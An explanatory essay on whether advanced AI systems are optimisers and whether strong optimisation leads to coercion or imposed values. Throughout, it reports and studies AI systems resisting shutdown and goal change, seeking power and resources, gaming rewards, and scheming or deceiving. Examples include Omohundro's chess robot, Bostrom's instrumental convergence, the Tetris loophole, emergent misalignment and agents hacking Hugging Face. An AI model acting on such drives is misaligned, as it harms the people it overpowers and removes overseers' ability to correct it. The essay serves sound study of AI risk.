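# Advanced AI as an optimiser: outcomes, coercion and imposed values

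## What it means to call an AI system an optimiser

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It imagines an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system resists every attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It does this because its goal gives no weight to anything except paperclips, not out of hatred.

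Many arguments about catastrophic AI risk start from the premise that a highly capable AI system is an optimiser, something that steers the world towards whatever its objective ranks highest. The conclusion is that such a system would override everyone else. Whether steering hard enough towards a goal must lead to coercion, or to one agent's values deciding how everyone else lives, depends partly on what "optimiser" means, and writers on AI use the word for several different things.

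### Steering towards improbable outcomes

*Optimization* (2026), an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory developed, explains that optimisation is present where the result is easier to predict than the steps, because something steers events towards a target. In its example, someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict that he will win but not which move he will make next. A ball rolling down a rugged mountain is the opposite case. An observer does better to follow the slope metre by metre, because assuming that the ball is heading for the bottom gives the wrong answer when it gets stuck in a pit halfway down.

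Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, put a number on this. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the objective. Find what share of them is at least as good as the outcome that actually occurred, weighting each by how probable it would be if nothing were steering. Then

optimisation power in bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

Each additional bit of optimisation halves the share of possible outcomes that are good enough. Reaching one of the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes therefore takes 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024, and reaching a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 19.9.

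The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. If only 1 in 1,024 random settings of a factory's machines would match its output, that output shows 10 bits of optimisation. But if one in four of the settings a competent foreman might try would do as well, the same output shows only 2 bits relative to the foreman. The number also depends on knowing the objective beforehand. Thirty coin flips always produce some string of heads and tails, and anyone who declares that string the goal afterwards can claim 30 bits. To avoid this, Yudkowsky proposes that an observer should attribute a goal to a system only if stating the goal, and how powerfully the system pursues it, shortens the total description of what happens.

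Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system by its behaviour over time instead of its final result. Such a system tends to move from a wide set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint's simplest example is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeated small corrections. If someone overwrites its running estimate halfway through, it still converges on 1.41421. A building crew also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the crew puts up another in the morning. Moving billiard balls do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

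A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle when the water would otherwise probably escape, so a test based only on results seems to make the cap an optimiser. Daniel Filan raised this counterexample in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). Flint's definition excludes the cap, because nothing brings back a water molecule that has already got out. Filan also raised the case of his own liver, without which his bank balance would be much lower. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which single part of a person earning money "does" the optimising.

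Resistance to interference matters for AI risk because an operator trying to stop or redirect a system is one more disturbance, and a system robust to that kind of disturbance would reach its target anyway. But a system can be robust to some disturbances and not others. Flint gives the example of a self-driving car, which may cope with being moved to a different place on the road but fail if someone alters a few critical bits of its code. A system can therefore be very good at overcoming obstacles in the world and still be easy to switch off or retarget, so its resistance to operator interference has to be assessed separately.

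Together the two accounts give a workable definition of an optimiser as a system that steers towards outcomes ranked highly by some objective, across a range of starting conditions. Strong optimisation reaches outcomes that would be very improbable without it. The research group Dovetail notes in *Optimization* that researchers have not agreed on the terms. Dovetail counts even a ball rolling into a valley as optimisation of a sort, and keeps the word "agent" for a special and more dangerous kind.

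### Three claims behind one word

Someone who calls an AI system an optimiser may mean that training optimised the system, that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as if it were optimising something, or that it internally searches over plans and ranks them by an objective. One of these can be true of a system without the others, and people arguing about risk often shift from one meaning to another.

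Optimisation during training is the easiest kind to establish. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network scores well on some target, so every trained network has been optimised, even one that only labels photographs. It does not follow that the network itself optimises anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Filan's example of a bottle cap, which a designer has optimised to hold water in but which runs no optimisation itself.

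In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer. One can trace the electricity through its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. One can read its program, which had already become too complicated even for its designers. Or one can work out the best move, given the goals and rules of chess, and expect the machine to play it. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance. He said that adopting it is a practical decision and does not commit anyone to the view that the machine really has desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and argues that where the stance is useful, perhaps indispensable, this is good evidence of real agency.

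The stance is hard to avoid with current AI agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet has a precise mathematical definition of "goal" that could be used to measure what such a system is pursuing.

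Under the strictest definition, used by Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. Behaviour alone can therefore never establish whether a system is an optimiser.

A chess program shows how each claim can hold without the next. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on about 15 billion estimates by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, of a player's chance of winning after a particular move. Training optimised the network to reproduce those estimates. On its own, the network takes a position and a move and returns an estimate, without steering towards any outcome. The researchers then added a rule to score every legal move and play the one with the highest expected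 value. With that rule, the program played online blitz chess against humans at a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. An opponent could now predict its play well by assuming that it aims to win, although no part of its training rewarded winning a game. Yet nobody had programmed it to look ahead through sequences of moves, and it compares individual moves rather than plans.

Training seems to have produced such a search inside the neural network of a related system, the strong chess engine Leela Chess Zero, though nobody programmed it in. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the engine that proposes moves, with the engine's external search switched off. On difficult puzzles, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. When they corrupted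 the activity on the square where that future move would land, the odds of the right current move fell by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%.

Finding look-ahead inside a system does not show that the system acts on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a chess network already found to look ahead. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which its middle layers find the winning move and its last layers discard it, usually for a quieter one. The look-ahead works normally in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's own estimate of who will win favours the discarded move. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from safe play, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of cases. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a Leela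 network in a position where it could give checkmate in one move. It gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%.

A network can contain a search and still be partly controlled by habits unrelated to it. This is evidence against inferring a system's aims from its training, as *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) does when it concludes that the real pattern in the behaviour of systems trained by optimisation is the maximisation of reward. A system that maximised its training target would have played the checkmates. It is also, more weakly, evidence against treating internal search as the mark of a dangerous system. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to make a system pursue its objective more consistently in unfamiliar situations, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. For the question of coercion,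 it matters most whether assuming a goal still predicts what the system does in new circumstances and when people get in its way.

### Reward, objective and expected utility

Utility function, loss function, reward function and preference ordering are four more terms that cause trouble, because people use them interchangeably even though they differ in ways that matter here. Peter Eckersley, in a paper arguing that an advanced AI should not have a utility function, lists all four together as the standard ways machine learning defines goals.

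Reward is a number that the training process assigns to behaviour to make some behaviour more likely in future. An objective is the ranking of outcomes that the trained system's behaviour promotes. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to either, so its objective may turn out to be reaching red things even though it was rewarded for reaching doors.

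A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability, and an expected utility maximiser picks the action for which that average is highest. Consider a system that runs a paperclip factory and has two options. It can keep the old machines, which make 100 boxes for certain, or refit the line, which gives an even chance of 200 boxes or 10. If utility is simply the number of boxes:

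| Action | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old machines | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| Refit the line | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 10 | 105 |

The system refits. Now let utility be the square root of the number of boxes, so each extra box adds slightly less utility than the one before. Keeping the old machines scores 10 and refitting scores about 8.7, so the system keeps them. Both versions have the same probabilities and rank outcomes the same way, with more boxes always better. A ranking of outcomes is therefore enough to calculate bits of optimisation, but not enough to predict which risks a system will take.

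The table also shows how the harm in the paperclip story arises. If refitting the line would poison a nearby river, its value in the table would still be 105, because the function does not include rivers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that an optimisation process can favour harmful actions without hatred or conscious intention if its decision criterion leaves out the harm. The paper also warns that a learned policy may differ substantially from the ideal policy that training aims at, and that not every AI system has a stable objective.

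Not every optimiser is an expected utility maximiser. Flint's tree grows towards its full size even after someone saws it off at the base, but it does so without calculating expected utility. The claim that any sufficiently competent agent must still behave like an expected utility maximiser rests on coherence arguments, which try to show that any other kind of agent can be exploited.

### Disliked outcomes, coercion and imposed values

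The paperclip maximiser brings about a world that everyone hates, does so by force, and leaves nobody any say in how to live. Because the story combines all three, readers can easily take an argument for one as an argument for the others.

People can dislike an outcome that involves no force. Suppose an AI system runs a bakery so well that customers freely choose to leave the one across the road. The rival baker hates the result, but nobody has threatened her or taken charge of how she lives. In a world of billions of people, almost any significant change will displease somebody, so we learn very little from showing that a strong optimiser would produce outcomes that some people dislike.

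Coercion means getting others to comply, or removing their ability to resist, by force or threat. People can be coerced and still be happy with the result. For example, a safety system in a chemical plant might bolt a door just as a worker is about to walk unknowingly into a room full of leaked gas. He cannot get through, but once he learns about the gas he is glad the door was bolted, and the only value the bolt served was his own wish to stay alive.

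An agent imposes its values when they determine how others must live without their consent, whether or not anyone uses force. For example, AI tutors might raise a whole generation according to their designer's idea of a good life, so thoroughly that no other way of living remains to choose. The tutors threaten no one and the pupils grow up content, but nobody ever asked the pupils or their parents whether they wanted this. Bostrom warned of something close to this, a "false utopia" that looks desirable now but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

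Different arguments apply to different items on this list. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could kill other agents, block their interference or persuade them to change their behaviour. The first two are coercion, and although persuasion is not necessarily coercive, it could still impose values on a large enough scale. He also worried that builders might make a system serve only themselves, in which case the problem is whose goals it pursues, even if it pursues them gently.

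There are four competing views on what strong optimisation leads to. The first is that a strong optimiser takes control whatever its final goal, because survival and resources help with almost any goal, a thesis that Bostrom (2012) called instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. The second is the sceptics' reply that capable AI need not be an optimiser in the sense this argument requires. The third is that hard optimisation itself imposes values, whoever directs it, partly because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. The fourth is that an optimiser can leave others free if their freedom is part of its objective or a constraint on its actions.

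## The view that a strong optimiser takes control

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out an early version of this view. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, applies this idea to a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own values letting anyone unplug it is a terrible choice. Omohundro predicts that, unless its designers are very careful, the robot will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" and will try to stop them from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

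This argument does not depend on how the robot works inside. Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. He also expects such systems to become more like expected utility maximisers as they improve themselves. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own preferences. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws. But the robot's resistance requires only that the robot compare possible futures by how much chess they contain, so it does not depend on this coherence argument.

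### Different goals, the same means

*The Superintelligent Will* divides the case into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes the thesis plausible, because a planner that ranks plans by how many paperclips they produce can get better at finding plans without changing how it ranks them. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts, because a system might plan very well and still lack what it needs to understand those facts fully.

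This claim is about what is possible. It implies that greater intelligence alone does not guarantee that a system will be humane, but it gives no reason to expect a paperclip maximiser rather than a kind system.

Instrumental convergence is the other thesis. Bostrom lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals, most of which Omohundro had already discussed:

- Survival. An agent need not value its own existence. If it expects more of what it values to happen while it is around to work for it, it has a reason to stay around.
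- Keeping its present goals. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. By the agent's present values that would be a disaster, so it has a reason to guard those values now. There are odd exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself value revenge, and lets its rivals see this, in order to deter them.
- Better thinking. A more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves everything the agent does afterwards. Omohundro doubts that programmers could forbid self-improvement, because a capable system would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building another system to do the forbidden computation.
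- Better technology, which turns the same materials into more of whatever the agent values.
- Resources. Almost any goal goes better with more space, time, matter and free energy.

People are not on this list, but they matter to the argument because they can interfere with the system. They can switch it off, rewrite its goals or build a rival to it. They also occupy land, burn fuel and are made of matter, all of which the system could put to other uses. An agent with an open-ended goal therefore has reasons to remove people's ability to stop it and to take what they are using. Omohundro sees no prior reason for it to care whom it hurts.

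Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while cooperation yields the most digits, then destroy them once it expects that to yield more. If so, a system's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong.

Turning on people in this way would be coercion. It would also impose values as a by-product, because people could not choose how to live on a planet given over to computing pi, even though the system has no aims about how they should live. The argument establishes that power would be useful to such an agent. Formal theorems about power-seeking, and the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of them, address whether a real AI system would therefore seek power.

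### Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known current version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With colleagues, they also wrote a shorter statement of the case, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* first claims that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The paper then claims that artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including scientific and military ones, is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. It concludes that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous.

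The claim about wrong goals goes further than the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns which goals are likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to leave a system with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes what follows from this, arguing in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

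Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect human laws to offer much protection against a superintelligence. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, they imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They think nobody can say when or how this arrangement would break down, but they are confident that the humans would end up with almost all the power. They add that AI systems that respected one another's property might still not respect people's, just as nobody regards a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn as a thief. Whether AIs would respect human property in this situation is central to a separate dispute about AI and the rule of law.

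### Competence that comes from consequences

According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with about 90% of the book but disagrees with some of its reasoning. His own argument, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), starts with an AI system competent enough to found and run innovative companies for years, or to invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would practically never achieve such things, so something must explain how the system finds the actions that do. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation also starts from how improbable such results would be by chance, but Byrnes wants to know what mechanism produces them.

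Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system imitates skilled people, or it relies on what he calls consequentialism, meaning that it has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, mainly produces consequentialism. Model-based planning, in which a system predicts the results of possible actions before choosing one, also produces it. Both techniques are meant to find actions that maximise an objective by any available means. Byrnes concludes that such systems will be ruthless, meaning indifferent to other people and to norms except as they affect the objective, unless someone adds something to prevent it.

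Byrnes calls these techniques "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn innocuous objectives into alarming ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an objective of maximising the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging her would be an effective way to do that. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". As evidence, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) cites the many programs that have exploited loopholes in their objectives, including one that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. These cases are good evidence that a search for high scores ignores what the programmer meant, but much weaker evidence about how a system would treat people, because a game like Tetris doesn't include people who could object to what the program does.

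### Why people are mostly not like this

Humans are a problem for this argument because Byrnes believes that their brains get their competence from reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not sociopaths. He attributes this to an unusual reward function that evolution gave the brain. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes one component of it, which he calls Approval Reward. When two people are paying attention to each other and one seems to feel good, the other feels good too. The effect spreads to situations where the other person is absent and one only imagines what they would think. As a result, people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching.

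Byrnes thinks it also changes how people plan. He suspects that someone saving up for a car is mostly enjoying herself already, because she is proud of the plan and tells her friends about it, rather than accepting something unpleasant now for a reward in three months. Plans that bring no approval along the way are so rare that people find them suspicious.

Rewarding a machine for good behaviour would not have the same effect. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule, Byrnes expects the robot to come to want her to notice it following rules. It could still want to break them when she isn't watching. He calls reward functions of this kind "behaviourist". He argues that the human reward function responds partly to a person's own thoughts and plans, so it can reward someone for wanting to be kind as well as for looking kind.

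Without such a reward, understanding people does not lead to caring about them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives can learn what Ahmed wants, and that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes. Knowing this gives the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already likes ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any.

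Approval Reward is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes says nobody has yet established all the details of how it works. But his argument about AI requires only that human kindness depends on some special ingredient that developers would have to add deliberately.

### Why current language models do not reassure him

Language models are the other apparent counterexample, since they are capable and mostly seem nice. Byrnes accepts that they are generally not scheming and attributes this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict human text. A model that has learned which word a person would write next can output that word itself, so it imitates human behaviour directly and picks up human niceness along with human skill.

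He estimates that about 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with a probability of 10^−50. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. On Yudkowsky's measure, pretraining would then supply about 156 bits of optimisation and the two later stages about 8 together. The figures are guesses, and even if they were right, little could be inferred from them about the model's goals, because eight bits are enough to pick out one pattern of behaviour from 256, and that pattern could be dishonest.

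Byrnes is worried about those later stages. Training on feedback favours behaviour that looks nice, whether the model will stay nice or turn on people when it gets the chance. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems then rewards success however the model achieves it. He thinks this makes callous behaviour more common, partly because heavy users have reported that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation.

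Byrnes argues that superintelligence will be ruthless whether or not it is built from language models. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method that chooses actions by their consequences. If someone does find a way to make language models superintelligent, it will be by making them choose actions that way too.

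In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science, as human civilisation did, the models would need some way of deciding which ideas to keep. He thinks only a process grounded in consequences could do this for centuries without going badly wrong, and that this process would gradually dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

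One commenter pointed out that humans in the box would also judge ideas by their results without becoming ruthless. A model that imitated human learning well enough might do the same. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that carries over to new subjects. Byrnes made this judgement in February 2026, about a technology that changes quickly. If it is wrong, a superintelligence built from language models might keep some human restraint.

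### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. AI systems can become far more capable than people in almost every field, and developers will build such systems.
2. A system that capable will be a strong optimiser, choosing its actions by their consequences in order to promote some objective. *The view that capable AI need not be an optimiser denies this premise.*
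3. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so capability alone will not make the objective humane.
4. Unless someone adds a special ingredient that nobody yet knows how to make, the objective will give no weight to people's welfare or consent for their own sake. *The view that an optimiser can leave others free denies that developers are stuck with this premise.*
5. For almost any such objective it helps to survive, to keep the objective and to gain resources, and people are an obstacle to all three.
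6. The system will be able to overpower people, and will gain more by doing so than it loses.

The conclusion is that the system will take control, by force if necessary.

On the view that hard optimisation imposes values whoever directs it, the argument does not need premise 4, though all six premises could still be true. According to this view, even a carefully chosen objective would omit something people value, and value is fragile enough that hard optimisation would destroy what the objective omits.

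### From getting results to ignoring consent

Premise 4 moves from a claim about competence to a claim about other people, and it does not follow from premise 2. A system can choose entirely by results and still give weight to consent, because whether people consent can be one of the results. In the paperclip factory example, refitting the line gains five boxes on average but poisons a river. Two systems that search equally well can make different decisions here. One whose objective ignores the neighbours' objections will refit the line, while one whose objective subtracts a box for each neighbour who objects will not refit it if six object.

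Byrnes can accept all of this, because his claim is about what programmers know how to write. A reward function that subtracts a box for each objection can only count the objections that reach it. A system maximising that reward would benefit from hiding the poisoning or making it difficult to complain, much as "don't lie" can turn into "don't get caught". The penalty for each objection also has to be large enough. Six objectors can outweigh five boxes, but they would not outweigh five million, and a superintelligence would face much larger potential gains than a factory manager.

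Kind and capable people are the best evidence against premise 4, since they show that a mind can plan well and still care what others want. Proponents of the view reply that these people's kindness has a separate source from their capability. Byrnes cites highly intelligent sociopaths as evidence that people can be capable without being kind. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that human kindness has been inconsistent. They note in their supplement that people did not respect the property rights of dodos or, until relatively recently, those of people from other cultures.

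Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has asked why machine learning could not have its own version of the evolutionary quirks that kept people from being maximally ruthless. A commenter raised this question under Byrnes's *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026). Byrnes answered that evolution had found the human reward function by trying many alternatives in an environment where niceness was an advantage. AI developers could in principle do the same, but each trial would require training another large system, which is extremely expensive. The niceness would also have to survive the change from the test environment to a world with superintelligence.

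This is a good answer to anyone who expects an intelligent AI to be kind automatically. But it makes premise 4 a prediction about what researchers will fail to invent, and Byrnes is more hopeful about that than Yudkowsky. In *Foom & Doom 2* he guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and in his own research he is trying to work out what those lines are.

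Byrnes also thinks that a superintelligence could have preferences about more than how the world ends up. In a comment under the essay, he gives an example that bears on consent. If a system wants a certain person to hold power in the end, its best plan might be to imprison him somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can and hand it over later. That plan fails if the system wants him to keep power throughout. A critic in the same discussion objected that such preferences may not last, because a system with a rule against committing murder itself will not necessarily build that rule into its successor, whereas a system that wants more people to stay alive has every reason to pass that goal on. Byrnes replied that a wish for the world to keep a certain property continuously would pass to a successor just as easily. If he is right, respect for consent would last if it were a preference about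 what happens to people at every stage, and not only a ban on the system's own bad acts.

### Why neither side convinces the other

By June 2026 Byrnes had come to think that the two sides of this debate were mostly reasoning well about different things. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* puts Yudkowsky and Soares on one side. They think continued progress leads directly to a scheming superintelligence that is not even slightly nice, unless someone makes a breakthrough in alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. The other side, for Byrnes, is almost everyone who works on language models. Many of them worry about scheming too, but they often expect it to result from haste, careless programmers or bad actors. Byrnes changed "probably" to "often" in that claim after a commenter objected that most people with serious worries expect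 scheming to emerge naturally and to be at least moderately hard to prevent.

In his view, careful thought about superintelligence gives good reasons to expect it to be ruthless without such a breakthrough, but current language models give good reasons to think that existing techniques are adequate for now and may well remain so. People who start from the theory therefore see friendly chatbots as irrelevant, while people who work with chatbots every day think the chatbots' behaviour contradicts the theory.

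Byrnes criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for using language models as evidence for their conclusion. Current models are nice and obedient in some contexts, and mean, defiant or plain weird in others. He thinks this supports the claim that future AI may be severely misaligned, but not that it definitely will be. He also rejects the idea that a "true core of intelligence" might come together inside a language model and wake up. He attributes this idea to Yudkowsky and Soares in what he admits is a mean caricature.

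Byrnes objects that many language-model researchers expect future models to keep building new knowledge without limit, and without people supplying the answers, but don't explain how. He argues that the process would need some standard of success to keep it on track, that this standard would function as an objective, and that enough training on it would remove the niceness the models had inherited from human text.

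He is less sure about the near future. When another commenter suggested that enough reinforcement learning might produce dangerous agents even from today's kind of model, Byrnes listed precautions that developers had not yet taken, such as fixing training environments that reward cheating, limiting reinforcement learning, or having teams of conscientious experts spend hours judging each output. He said he had no strong opinion on whether such measures would be enough. Someone else proposed a position that his account leaves out, that current techniques will fail for superintelligence but will work for long enough to produce AI systems that can solve the problem. Byrnes considers that a separate debate because it assumes that superintelligence would be ruthless without a breakthrough, which many language-model researchers do not accept.

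## The view that capable AI need not be an optimiser

The argument for AI takeover risk assumes that a sufficiently capable AI system would choose actions by how well their consequences promote some objective. Sceptics accept that AI systems may become extremely capable but think this assumption misdescribes the systems developers are building. Their arguments concern how reward affects a network, what language models learn from human text, and whether advanced AI must be a single agent.

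### Trained by reward without wanting it

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a very intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward or seize control of whatever provides it. Textbooks can suggest otherwise, because they describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward. Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without finishing its task over finishing the task without reward.

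He starts with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in her brain, and her brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as remembering that the pizza shop is nearby or raising the slice to her mouth. Those thoughts are about friends and pizza, so she becomes keener to go out for pizza. If she had been thinking about how much the pizza would stimulate her reward circuitry, her brain would have strengthened that thought too, and she would have become slightly more like a person who cares about reward for its own sake.

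The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens what the network was doing at the time, which mostly concerned rubbish and bins. Later the robot may become clever enough to work out what the button does. That alone gives it no reason to press the button, because its training never strengthened a habit of acting to get the button pressed. Turner adds that a robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and the robot would end up tidying less.

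Some reinforcement learning algorithms come with proofs that they find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Value iteration keeps a table of how good each situation is. It calculates each value from the reward available in that situation plus the value of the best situation it leads to, usually with a small discount for delay, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Suppose each step of delay takes off 1%, and some cocaine 100 steps away would bring a reward of 1,000. From here the cocaine is worth 1,000 × 0.99^100, or about 366, which is more than a nearby pizza worth 10. An agent following the finished table would go to the cocaine even if it had never tried it. Turner replies that the proofs assume conditions that no real agent meets. An AI system that tried every possible action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so real systems will not explore that thoroughly.

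Another objection is that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, so it should favour systems that want reward. Turner answers that evolution did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Training also selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. In the maze with red doors, an agent that wants doors, one that wants red things and one that wants reward would all score the same.

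If Turner is right, nobody can infer a system's objective from its reward. But his robot is still an optimiser. It steers towards a world where the rubbish is in the bin, and it protects that goal from change, which is one of the means on Bostrom's list. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the AI would probably seek control of the button after all, to stop anyone using it to change the AI's values. Turner's argument therefore removes one reason to expect a takeover, but Bostrom's reason still applies.

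The essay is also limited in scope. In 2023 Turner added a note that it addresses "model-free" methods, which make high-scoring actions more likely without learning to predict what actions lead to. Byrnes's argument is partly about systems that plan with such predictions. Turner also wrote that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen thoughts about reward in a robot that has none, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward and about AI systems that seek it. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

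### A character learned from human text

Byrnes thinks current language models are nice because they imitate people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop a similar idea into a theory of how these models behave. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

To predict how a story continues, a model has to represent the people in it. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can continue the story plausibly only if it keeps track of what each of them wants and knows. During pre-training, a model learns to produce a vast range of such characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas. Later training selects and refines one, the Assistant that users talk to, and the system's behaviour largely follows from the Assistant's traits.

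Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, which is one kind of evidence for this view. Language models trained to write code with security holes in answer to ordinary programming requests began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. This no longer happened when researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by treating each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

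In an example with invented figures, a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest assistant would insert a security hole into someone's code unasked once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one half the time. A single example of insecure code then raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 83%. If the user asked for the hole, both kinds of assistant would be equally likely to supply it, so the probability would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training only updates a model's beliefs in this way, but the comparison explains why a change in the request can matter so much.

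The Assistant also behaves in ways that make sense for a character but would be strange for a system built from scratch. When a user asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave it that goal. They think the model produced a goal that AIs have in stories because the Assistant is an AI. A model's statement that its goal is making paperclips is therefore poor evidence that it has been pursuing that goal, but a model that acted out such a story with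 real tools could still do harm.

Evidence also comes from inside the networks. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger when narrow training makes the model broadly malicious. The pattern also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, and researchers can make the bad behaviour more or less common by strengthening or weakening the pattern. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may make their theory look better supported than it is, because researchers may find patterns that come from human text easier to interpret than patterns that later training creates.

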